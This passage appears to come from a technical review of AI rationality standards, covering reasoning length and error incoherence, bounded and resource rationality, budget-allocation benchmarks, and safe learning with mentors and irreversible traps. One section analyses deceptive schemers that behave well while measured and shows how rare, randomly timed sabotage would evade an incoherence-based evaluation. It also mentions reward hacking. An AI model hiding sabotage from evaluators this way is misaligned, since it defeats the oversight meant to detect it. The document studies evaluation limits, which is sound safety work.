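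Accuracy does not explain the finding about length in the same way. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, which would tend to lower the score. Long and short attempts at the same question were almost equally accurate.

### Whether long reasoning causes the variation

The questions themselves might explain why longer attempts end in more varied answers. One critic suggested that a long argument can make more of the answers to a question seem plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out, because the number of plausible answers to a single question could still grow with length. The finding is not trivial, despite another reader's objection that harder tasks cause more mistakes, because a harder task could just as well cause a model to make the same mistake every time.

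An attempt may also be long because it went wrong. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that most failed attempts go wrong early, and that the model then produces many more steps that are each plausible but build on the mistake.

Changing the amount of reasoning directly is a better test of cause and effect. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would be identical. Reasoning raised this probability for both models on all five benchmarks. For Qwen3-32B on a set of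 mathematics problems, it rose from 30% to 49%.

The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the two conditions had different sets of wrong answers. When Althoubi used only problems that a model got wrong at least twice in each condition, the probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

These results do not contradict the link between longer reasoning and inconsistent answers, because turning reasoning on is different from letting it run unusually long. But they do make it unsafe to conclude that more reasoning generally makes a model less consistent. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied. Unusually long reasoning is a sign that the model might answer differently next time, but it may not be the cause.

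### From errors to goals

In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues treat their results as some evidence that when future AI systems fail, the failures may resemble industrial accidents, with no consistent unintended goal behind them. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

The critical post's author objects that the paper assumes there are no deceptive schemers, systems that behave well under observation so they can pursue a hidden goal later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would appear as bias, because it would consistently bring about a specific outcome we don't want. The post's author told another reader that schemers would look incoherent but friendly while anyone was measuring them.

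Sohl-Dickstein's reply works only if the schemer acts on its goal in most of the attempts that the evaluator scores. If it waits until after the test to act, error-incoherence will describe only its ordinary mistakes. If it makes no ordinary mistakes but deliberately sabotages one attempt in 1,000, chosen at random, it will almost always succeed when the evaluator repeats the task. Its error-incoherence will then be 0.999, so the sabotage will look like random error.

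The measure also compares separate attempts, so it does not show whether a model is consistent within a single attempt. One reader imagined a model that picks a random goal for each attempt and then pursues it. The reader expected such a model to lose track of its goal and act aimlessly, but if it didn't, each attempt could be dangerous even though no two had the same goal.

Training on a badly chosen objective could also produce consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues believe this hardly affected their tasks, most of which had well-defined correct answers. But they worry that when developers do reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve. They therefore recommend putting relatively more work into preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted.

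Inconsistent answers are not always errors. In an example Hägele and colleagues chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switches between two answers about being disconnected in almost every sample. Graham and colleagues note that a perfectly coherent model might vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model is indifferent between them. They wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both, put each to a model 20 times, and had Claude Opus 4.8 group the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5, averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question.

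A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. Researchers use models like this as stand-ins for misaligned AI because the training also makes them behave badly in unrelated situations. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the model gave five incompatible identities. A model can therefore misbehave widely without having a stable goal. However, this model's training was unusually narrow, and it also got worse at school mathematics.

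If a model's failures on a task mostly disappear when it tries again, it was probably not competently and consistently pursuing one unintended outcome in the scored attempts at that task. This is little evidence about goals that the task gave the model no reason to act on, and a science exam gives it few reasons to act on any goal. If the failures recur, they may come from a goal or from ignorance. To tell which, the evaluator has to test the model on new tasks where the two would lead to different errors.

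## Rationality with limited computation

An agent that keeps making the same mistake may lack the time or computing power to find the right answer. Economists' standard model did not account for these limits. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticized the model for describing a person who knows almost everything relevant about their surroundings, has stable preferences, and can calculate which available action ranks highest. He wanted to replace that person with one who had realistic information and computing abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* now covers accounts of this kind from fields including psychology, biology and computer science.

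### Settling for good enough

Simon proposed that people often satisfice, meaning they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. In his example, a house seller would be satisfied with $15,000. A rational seller would presumably prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but may have to answer each offer before seeing the next, and waiting can be expensive.

Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and each week of waiting costs $1,250. The best aspiration level, a, is the one at which the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it:

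(20,000 − a)² / 20,000 = 1,250.

This gives a = $15,000. If waiting cost only $200 a week, the best level would be $18,000. Satisficing can therefore be the best available policy if the agent sets its aspiration level well.

An evaluator can easily test whether a seller is satisficing if she knows the seller's aspiration level. The test is harder if she has to infer the level from the seller's choices. A seller who refuses $16,000 and later accepts $14,000 may be inconsistent, or may have lowered the level after a run of poor offers. The evaluator has to specify in advance how the level may change, or almost any series of sales will pass the test.

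### From the best action to the best program

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that researchers managed to calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but did not consider changing the rest of the agent's design. They compare four more general standards:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived so far.
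- A calculatively rational agent eventually works out which action was best when it started thinking.
- A metalevel rational agent chooses the best combination of computations and action for each decision, taking into account the time the computations use.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

No real machine can be perfectly rational in a non-trivial environment, because working out the best action takes time. Calculative rationality requires only that an agent eventually find the action that would have been best when it started computing, even if circumstances have since changed. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock.

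Metalevel rationality counts the time a chess program spends analysing moves, but not the time it spends deciding which moves to analyse. That decision is often harder than finding a good move. An engineer can limit the search with a simple rule, but the program will then sometimes analyse the wrong moves and fall short of metalevel rationality. It is hard to justify the simple rule as long as we consider one decision at a time.

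Bounded optimality avoids this problem because it applies to the program, which generates all of the agent's actions and computations, including any decisions about what to compute. The best program is

l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average utility that the program achieves.

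A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can store about 67 million bits, so it has about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. At least one of them must have the best average result against a given group of chess grandmasters under tournament rules. The computer can run that program, though nobody knows which one it is.

A program can be bounded-optimal and still make some clearly bad choices, because this standard is based on average results. For example, the best program for the delivery robot's small computer might be "take the bridge unless it is raining". The robot would then sometimes cross a bridge that a minute's thought would have ruled out.

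Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best program in some simple cases. Suppose an agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it must answer within 6 seconds, it should run the 5-second procedure. If it has no deadline but each second reduces the answer's value by 0.05, the net values are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, so it should run the 7-second procedure.

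Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The seven-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so it averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of procedures does better.

In other cases, a sequence of programs is best. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives, without knowing when that will be. The best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, because a fast network in the sequence often had an answer ready when the next letter came early.

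### Allowing for a faster machine

The exact best program can depend on minor details of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, modelled on the way computer scientists compare algorithms without worrying about constant factors in speed. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

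V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here V* is the program's lowest utility in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, the program would do at least as well as any rival in sufficiently complex environments if it ran on a machine k times as fast.

Under this looser standard, one program can handle any deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and gives its best answer when time runs out. Suppose the deadline is 7 seconds. The procedure for 8 seconds is at least as good as the best one for 7, and the program finishes it after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast would finish it in under 4 seconds. The same arithmetic works for any deadline, so k never has to be more than 4.

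However, the looser standard is a very weak test. A program passes even if it needs a machine a million times as fast. No finite set of trials can show that a program fails, because n₀ may be higher than the complexity of every environment tested.

### Subtracting the cost of thinking

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed a standard called resource rationality. As Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, describe it, the agent maximises the difference between expected utility and the cost of computation:

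net value of a strategy = its expected utility − the cost of the computation it uses.

Benthall and Lujan (2026) explain in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* that this adds a penalty for thinking to the agent's utility function.

Suppose an agent can act now for an expected payoff of 10, or first run a computation that would raise the expected payoff to 11 but carries a penalty of 2. Running it would give an expected net payoff of 9, so the agent should act now. If the penalty were only 0.5, the expected net payoff would be 10.5, and the agent should run the computation first.

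A computation of this kind is useful because it might change what the agent does. In the original example, the bridge was worth 8 to the delivery robot and the slow road was worth 7. If the robot could calculate for certain whether the bridge would hold, it would cross 80% of the time and take the slow road otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. The calculation is therefore worth doing as long as it reduces the robot's payoff by no more than 1.4. It will confirm the robot's original plan four times out of five, but it is still worthwhile because the robot can't know the result in advance.

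Looking only one step ahead can also mislead an agent. Suppose two computations carry a penalty of 2 each, and neither helps without the other, but together they raise the expected payoff from 10 to 15 before penalties. An agent that considers them one at a time will run neither, although running both would give it an expected net payoff of 11.

### When the evaluator can choose the costs

If the evaluator can freely choose the penalties for computation, any behaviour counts as resource-rational. She can assume that the agent's strategy carries no penalty and that every alternative carries a prohibitively large one. This is Shah's construction with computation penalties in place of utilities.

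To avoid this, she has to measure the computation separately, for example in seconds or tokens, and deduct the same amount of payoff per unit in every decision. An agent can then fail. Suppose it declines a 10-second computation that would raise its payoff by 3, but runs a 20-second computation that raises its payoff by 1. Declining the first is rational only if the deduction is at least 0.3 per second, and running the second only if it is at most 0.05, so no constant deduction fits both choices.

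Hu and colleagues looked for resource rationality in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. They wrote 3,000 puzzles, each with 3 to 16 yes-or-no variables, the results of several trials, and a logical rule such as "both must be true". The model had to work out which two variables determined the outcome.

A model could check the possible pairs of variables one at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate pairs that don't fit. How well elimination works depends on the rule. Ten variables form 45 pairs. If four of the variables are true in a trial with a positive outcome, 6 pairs remain when the rule requires both variables to be true, and 24 remain when it requires exactly one to be true.

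Another language model classified the strategy in each answer, and its labels matched human labels on 86 of 100 test cases. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables, and used elimination more often as the number grew. For rules that made elimination inefficient, the DeepSeek models used it less and the Qwen models hardly used it at all. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerged without an explicit reward for saving computation.

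The models' strategies varied with the puzzle, though the puzzle's size left much of the variation unexplained. The best statistical model had a pseudo-R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, of only 0.16. But Hu and colleagues did not measure how much computation each strategy took, or how accurate a model would have been with the other strategy. They saw that the models avoided elimination and inferred that it was not worth the computation. If the models had used it, the same reasoning would have implied that it was worth the computation.

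They also acknowledge that long reasoning may reflect a model's difficulty keeping track of intermediate results rather than a decision to work harder. In a stronger test, an evaluator would have each model solve the same puzzles with both strategies, record accuracy and tokens used, and set a price per token. She could then predict which strategy the model would choose on new puzzles.

### Sharing a budget among six problems

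*R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) measured computation directly. It gave models contests of six problems with one shared budget, which was counted in tokens when the models had no tools and in actions when they did. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used on average without a limit. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, in random order, and there were 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles.

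Wang and colleagues also ran each problem on its own, five times at each of five budget levels, then calculated which division of the budget would give the most correct answers on average. Suppose there are two problems, A and B, and 500 tokens. The model solves A 80% of the time with 100 tokens and 90% of the time with 400. It never solves B with 100 tokens, but solves it 70% of the time with 400. Giving 100 tokens to A and 400 to B yields 1.5 correct answers on average, while the reverse yields 0.9. The gap ratio is the share of the best division's score that the model failed to achieve in the real contest.

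The best division scored higher than the model did in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and subject, and tied in the other. In programming, with no tools and the 20% budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.38 problems per contest, compared with 3.12 for the best division, a gap ratio of 56%. The tie was in mathematics, where Claude Opus 4.8 solved 4.46 problems per contest with tools and the 20% budget.

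Part of the gap comes from the method, because picking the highest of several measured success rates favours rates that were high by luck. If a model's true success rate is 50% at each of two budget levels, the higher of the two five-run averages will be 62% on average. The best division also depends on how often the model would solve each problem with each amount of computation, and the model didn't have this information. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the best division's score as a diagnostic, not as a score the model could have been sure of reaching.

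They also report that, without tools and with the 80% budget, dividing the budget equally would have beaten several models' own choices. This comparison is weak because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 separate attempts solved it with little enough computation. If each attempt had a 10% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed 93% of the time.

Accuracy by problem position provides better evidence. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. The problems were in random order, so the later ones were no harder. The models had probably used too much of their budget on the early ones. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main cause. When two models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their success rate averaged only 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone.

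Wang and colleagues also made three models, with tools and the 20% budget, work on every problem once before taking a second step on any of them. This rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10, about two thirds of the way to the best division's 4.90, and it raised the other two models' programming scores as well. The models already had all the information the rule requires, so on these contests they had been using a worse program than one they could run. But the same rule lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics score from 4.48 to 4.04. Wang and colleagues suggest that running code gives a model useful evidence about whether to keep working on a programming problem, whereas a quick look at a mathematics problem often doesn't.

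More capable models did not consistently divide their budgets better. GPT-5.5 ranked highest on an index of general capability but had the largest gap ratio, 44%, on mathematics without tools at the 20% budget. However, each budget depended on how much the model normally wrote, so GPT-5.5 had only 38 tokens per problem in that test, and few models could do much with so few.

### Comparing a model with a perfect reasoner

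Qian and He's rational value risk, the measure described earlier, is the utility that a model loses compared with a perfectly rational counterpart. It includes no penalty for computation. They define the counterpart as the same kind of model with the best possible parameters, the numbers set in training. This resembles bounded optimality, with the parameters as the program. Their experiments, however, use different counterparts. For mathematics and programming, the counterpart always gets full marks, so the measure is the error rate. For conversation, the counterpart is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, while the models they compared with it had between 7 and 72 billion. A small model might fall well short of either counterpart even with the best possible parameters, so the experiments do not measure the quantity in the definition.

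Qian and He usually took 64 answers to each question. They tested Tülu-3-8B after each of three successive stages of training: imitating example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and learning from automatically checked answers. Its error rate on school mathematics was 0.412 after the first stage, 0.142 after the second and 0.139 after the third. On hard competition problems, it stayed between 0.989 and 0.995. Qian and He conclude that training a model towards the right values reduces irrationality but does not remove it. However, these error rates may only reflect the model's mathematical ability.

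Taking the most common of several answers also helped. On the MATH benchmark, increasing the number of answers from 2 to 32 lowered Tülu-3-8B's loss from 0.333 to 0.182. Qian and He count this as an improvement in rationality. Under resource rationality, it is an improvement only if the reduction in loss outweighs the penalty for the extra computation. The 30 extra answers reduced the loss by an average of 0.005 each, so the penalty per answer would have to be smaller than that.

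Qian and He also prove a limit on the sampling error. With M questions, K answers to each and an exact way to check them, the estimate is within

√(2 ln(6/δ) / M) + √(2 ln(6/δ) / (MK))

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 questions, 64 answers each and a δ of 0.05, this is 0.098 + 0.012 = 0.11. Almost all of it comes from the number of questions, so collecting more answers to the same questions would hardly help. The formula also assumes that the evaluator has the right counterpart.

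### Deciding without knowing all of mathematics

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that estimates made with limited computation can't be expected to follow the laws of probability, because following those laws itself takes computation. Suppose two mathematical statements are equivalent, but proving it would take years. An agent that gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.5 is open to a Dutch book, although it may have reasoned as well as it could in the time available.

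Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality that doesn't assume it. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Expected utility theory's only recommendation is to calculate the digit, which is probably infeasible. An agent that can't predict the digit better than a coin toss should take the 0.6.

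Their theory applies to an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. For each decision, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives a reward. The theory does not use regret because it does not define the rewards the other options would have given.

The agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate and rₜ its reward at step t, the average of eₜ − rₜ over all steps so far must either approach zero or end up at or below it as the number of steps grows.

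It must also have good reason to reject its rivals, which Oesterheld and colleagues call hypotheses. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward. The evaluator chooses which hypotheses to include, for example all those that a computer can run within a certain time limit. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has to test it by following its recommendation infinitely often. The hypothesis's record is

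the sum, over all tests so far, of (the reward received − the reward promised).

The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

Each requirement rules out a trivial way of satisfying the other. An agent that always estimated 0 would never overestimate, but a hypothesis could recommend an option sure to pay 0.6 and accurately promise more than the agent's estimate. If an agent always estimated 1, no hypothesis could promise more, but the agent would overestimate.

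Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain payment, which varies, and a reward equal to a new, distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the certain payment and predicts a reward of that amount. Another always recommends the digit and predicts slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, following either recommendation yields at least the predicted reward on average. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least as high as both predictions, and its rewards must match its estimates. It can achieve this only by almost always taking the digit when the certain payment is below 0.5, and the payment when it is above 0.5.

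Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its balance. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, so it eventually can't afford to win. Small allowances let every hypothesis bid again later, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

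If the agent can always efficiently identify an option that pays at least some known amount, its long-run average reward will provably be at least the average of those amounts. So nobody can keep taking money from an agent that can always decline the deal. A similar guarantee covers options whose average payoff the agent can calculate even though it can't predict the individual payoffs.

The theory also covers decisions that depend on the agent's own program. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance and so have a reason to make the opposite choice, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' standard learns to choose the first option almost every time. Two such agents can learn to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's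 dilemma, but the theory also allows many other outcomes.

### Which standards an evaluator can use

A standard may be easy for an agent to meet but hard for an evaluator to check, or the reverse.

| Standard | What the evaluator needs | Can a finite test show failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | The aspiration level and how it may change | Yes |
| Bounded optimality | The best program for the machine | Yes, by finding a better program |
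| Asymptotic bounded optimality | A proof covering all sufficiently complex environments | No |
| Resource rationality | The payoff and cost of each strategy, and a fixed price for computation | Yes |
| Bounded inductive rationality | The agent's estimates, its rewards and its tests of rival hypotheses, without end | No |
| Rational value risk | The score of the rational counterpart | Yes, if the counterpart is attainable |

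An evaluator can't calculate how far a language model falls short of bounded optimality, because finding the best program for a realistic machine is infeasible. But she can show that the model falls short by finding one better program that the same machine can run. The simple rule that improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score provided such a program for the contests in that test. Resource rationality is also practical to apply in small tasks, where an evaluator can list the strategies and measure how much computation each one uses.

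Bounded inductive rationality is the easiest of the demanding standards to meet, because the auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. But its guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent could make a billion foolish choices and still meet the standard. The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, which is safe only if a failed test does no lasting damage.

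## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

Learning theory usually judges an agent by its regret, which compares its results with those of a reference policy, often the best one available. Over T steps,

regret(T) = the reference policy's expected total reward − the agent's expected total reward.

The agent may start with no knowledge of its environment, but its average regret, regret(T) / T, must tend to zero as T grows. Suppose the delivery robot starts work in a new town with two routes, worth 8 and 7 on average. It takes the worse route 100 times in its first 10,000 trips and 200 times in its first million. Its total regret rises from 100 to 200, but its average regret falls from 0.01 to 0.0002 per trip. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes this condition as a way to formalise the idea that an agent learns its environment. This standard of rationality allows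 any number of mistakes as long as they become rare.

The robot can meet this standard because a trip on the worse route costs it one point and leaves it free to choose again.

### Traps

In an example from Kosoy, an agent earns 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it earns 0 forever after. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to guess its first action. However it chooses, its expected regret over 1,000 steps is at least about 500 in one of the two environments. Over a million steps it is at least about 500,000, so the average regret per step stays at about 0.5 or more no matter how long the agent runs.

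Researchers usually avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and return the agent to its starting point after each one. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state, so an agent already in a trap incurs no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms built to meet this last standard in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is harmless in a simulation but not in a spacecraft or an operating theatre.

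Irreversible choices are common outside the laboratory. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the example of a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up. The paper's learning methods can handle such environments, but someone has to tell the agent in advance which states each action can lead to.

### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker standard than low regret, is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best it could still get from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can therefore satisfy the definition.

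Suppose a robot has pulled a lever 50 times and gained nothing. Everything it has seen is also consistent with a computable environment that gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st pull. If the robot never pulled the lever again, it would forever fall short of the best possible reward in that environment. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore pull the lever a 51st time, and by the same argument a 52nd, and so on without end.

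If each pull of the lever has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 500 pulls is 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero unless the opportunity to pull stops recurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that any given event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The word fits a robot that can't move better than one whose lever has been removed. Cohen and colleagues wouldn't call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

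The theorem assumes that the agent can't keep its reward close to the maximum forever in its real environment, since otherwise it would have nothing to gain by exploring. It also gives no estimate of how long destruction will take. Most importantly, it requires the agent to become optimal in every computable environment, however far-fetched. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He was not asymptotically optimal because he never tested this, which seems a good reason to reject asymptotic optimality as a requirement of rationality.

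### Letting someone else explore

An agent can learn without this requirement if it can ask somebody who knows the dangers. In Kosoy's model, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor, who must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent acts for itself only when confident that an action is safe. For an agent that looks about H steps ahead, total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of requests for help grows like H^(1/4). If H is 10,000, average regret is about 0.1 per step and the agent makes about 10 requests, ignoring constants that may be large. The agent can do better than its advisor, but the proof covers only finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment.

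Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, for any computable environment. It asks a mentor to act whenever it expects to learn enough from watching. Its rate of asking falls to zero, and its expected future reward eventually at least matches what it would get by following the mentor. They tested a simplified version on a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked its mentor to act in about 7% of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it could still destroy itself while acting on a wrong belief.

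### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the danger into the score. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a crashed vehicle as well as a disaster for society. In each round t, the agent observes an input xₜ and takes an action yₜ. The payoff, μₜ(xₜ, yₜ), is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T rounds is the product

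μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × ... × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

If an agent's payoff in each round is its chance of surviving that round, a payoff of 0.999 every time gives a near-perfect average, but the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance, the agent would need to keep the risk in each round to about one in 100,000.

Average regret can decrease while the chance of survival falls sharply. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and is otherwise safe. Its average regret is 0.0001, and it has a 37% chance of surviving. If it makes 1,000 such mistakes in a million rounds, its average regret is ten times lower, but its chance of surviving is about one in 23,000.

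Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds minus the agent's, when both face the same inputs. This total regret, not just its average, must tend to zero as tasks get longer. The share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor must also tend to zero, since otherwise it could ask every time. When the agent asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does the same, but it never observes the payoffs.

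To learn anything about rounds in which it doesn't ask, the agent has to generalise. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for some number L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × the distance between x and x′.

Suppose the inputs are wind speeds at the robot's bridge, and L is 0.0001 per km/h. If the mentor crosses in a 30 km/h wind, then the risk of crossing in a 32 km/h wind is at most 0.0002 higher than the risk of whatever the mentor would have done in that wind.

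### Why similarity is not enough

This assumption alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking the mentor tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and divides that interval into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is slightly risky in the middle of the section and safe at the edges, so the payoffs satisfy the similarity assumption. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in the next.

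Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a request, and the agent can only guess in them. It will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds, with an average risk of 0.000025 each time, so its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000.

### Acting when the situation is familiar

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. In the main version of the positive theorem, the policy must come from a class that the agent knows and that has finite VC dimension. With two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class includes a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, suppose each rule in a class allows crossing a bridge only if the wind is below some limit. At a single wind speed, some rules allow crossing and others forbid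 it. But no rule allows crossing at one speed and forbids it at a lower one, so the VC dimension is 1. The inputs must also be random enough that they aren't concentrated in a tiny region. They don't need to be random if the class meets a stricter condition, called finite Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In occasional random rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree. In other rounds, it samples a policy according to the weights. It then finds the most similar recorded input for which the mentor took the action that policy proposes. If that input is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

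Suppose the robot draws the rule "cross below 40 km/h" on a day when the wind is 33 km/h. It crosses if the mentor once crossed at 32, but asks if the closest recorded crossing was at 20. The weights limit how often the robot differs from its mentor, and the familiarity check limits the danger when it does.

With one-dimensional inputs such as wind speed, the number of mistakes grows roughly like T^(1/3), while the extra risk from each shrinks like T^(−2/3). Again ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds would produce about 100 mistakes with an extra risk of 0.0001 each, or 0.01 in total. A billion rounds would produce about 1,000 mistakes, but the total extra risk would be 0.001. The total falls because the agent is given the task's length and requires closer matches for longer tasks. It asks in about 10% of rounds in the shorter task and 3% in the longer one.

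### From survival to reward

A delivery robot can avoid breaking parcels by never leaving its depot, but then it delivers nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reward. In its setting, the agent's actions affect which states it reaches later, some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each then takes its own actions. If the mentor avoids Kosoy's trap and the agent falls into it, every step the agent spends there counts toward its regret.

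The extension uses nearly the same method and guarantees that both average regret and the rate of asking for help tend to zero. The similarity assumption now also requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar state give nearly the same chances of reaching each next state.

The catastrophe guarantee also implies high reward, because the agent never sees the payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that fits the similarity assumption. For any set of states, one such function tracks the probability of moving into that set. If regret is small for all of these functions, the agent visits each set of states about as often as the mentor does, and so earns about as much. If total regret in the catastrophe model over T steps is at most R for all such payoffs, regret in reward is at most (T + 1) × R, provided that rewards lie between 0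 and 1 and also satisfy the similarity assumption. With 10,000 steps and an R of 0.01, the agent earns at most about 100 points less than the mentor, out of a possible 10,000.

This guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as its mentor, so an agent with an overcautious mentor may learn to be overcautious too. It also doesn't imply that an agent can earn a high reward in a particular environment just by staying safe there. The robot in its depot would fail the test, because its guarantee would not hold for payoffs that depend on other states.

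Learning also becomes extremely slow when describing a state takes many dimensions. With n dimensions, the rate of asking falls roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. The rate reaches 10% after about 10,000 steps with one dimension, but takes about 10²² steps with ten.

### The mentor and the measure of similarity

All of these guarantees depend on the mentor. If the mentor has a 37% chance of getting through the task, an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the application without one. A bad mentor can also be worse than none. In simulations in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), learners given data from an adversarial expert could have higher regret than uninformed ones, because they inferred from the data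 that they were in a different world.

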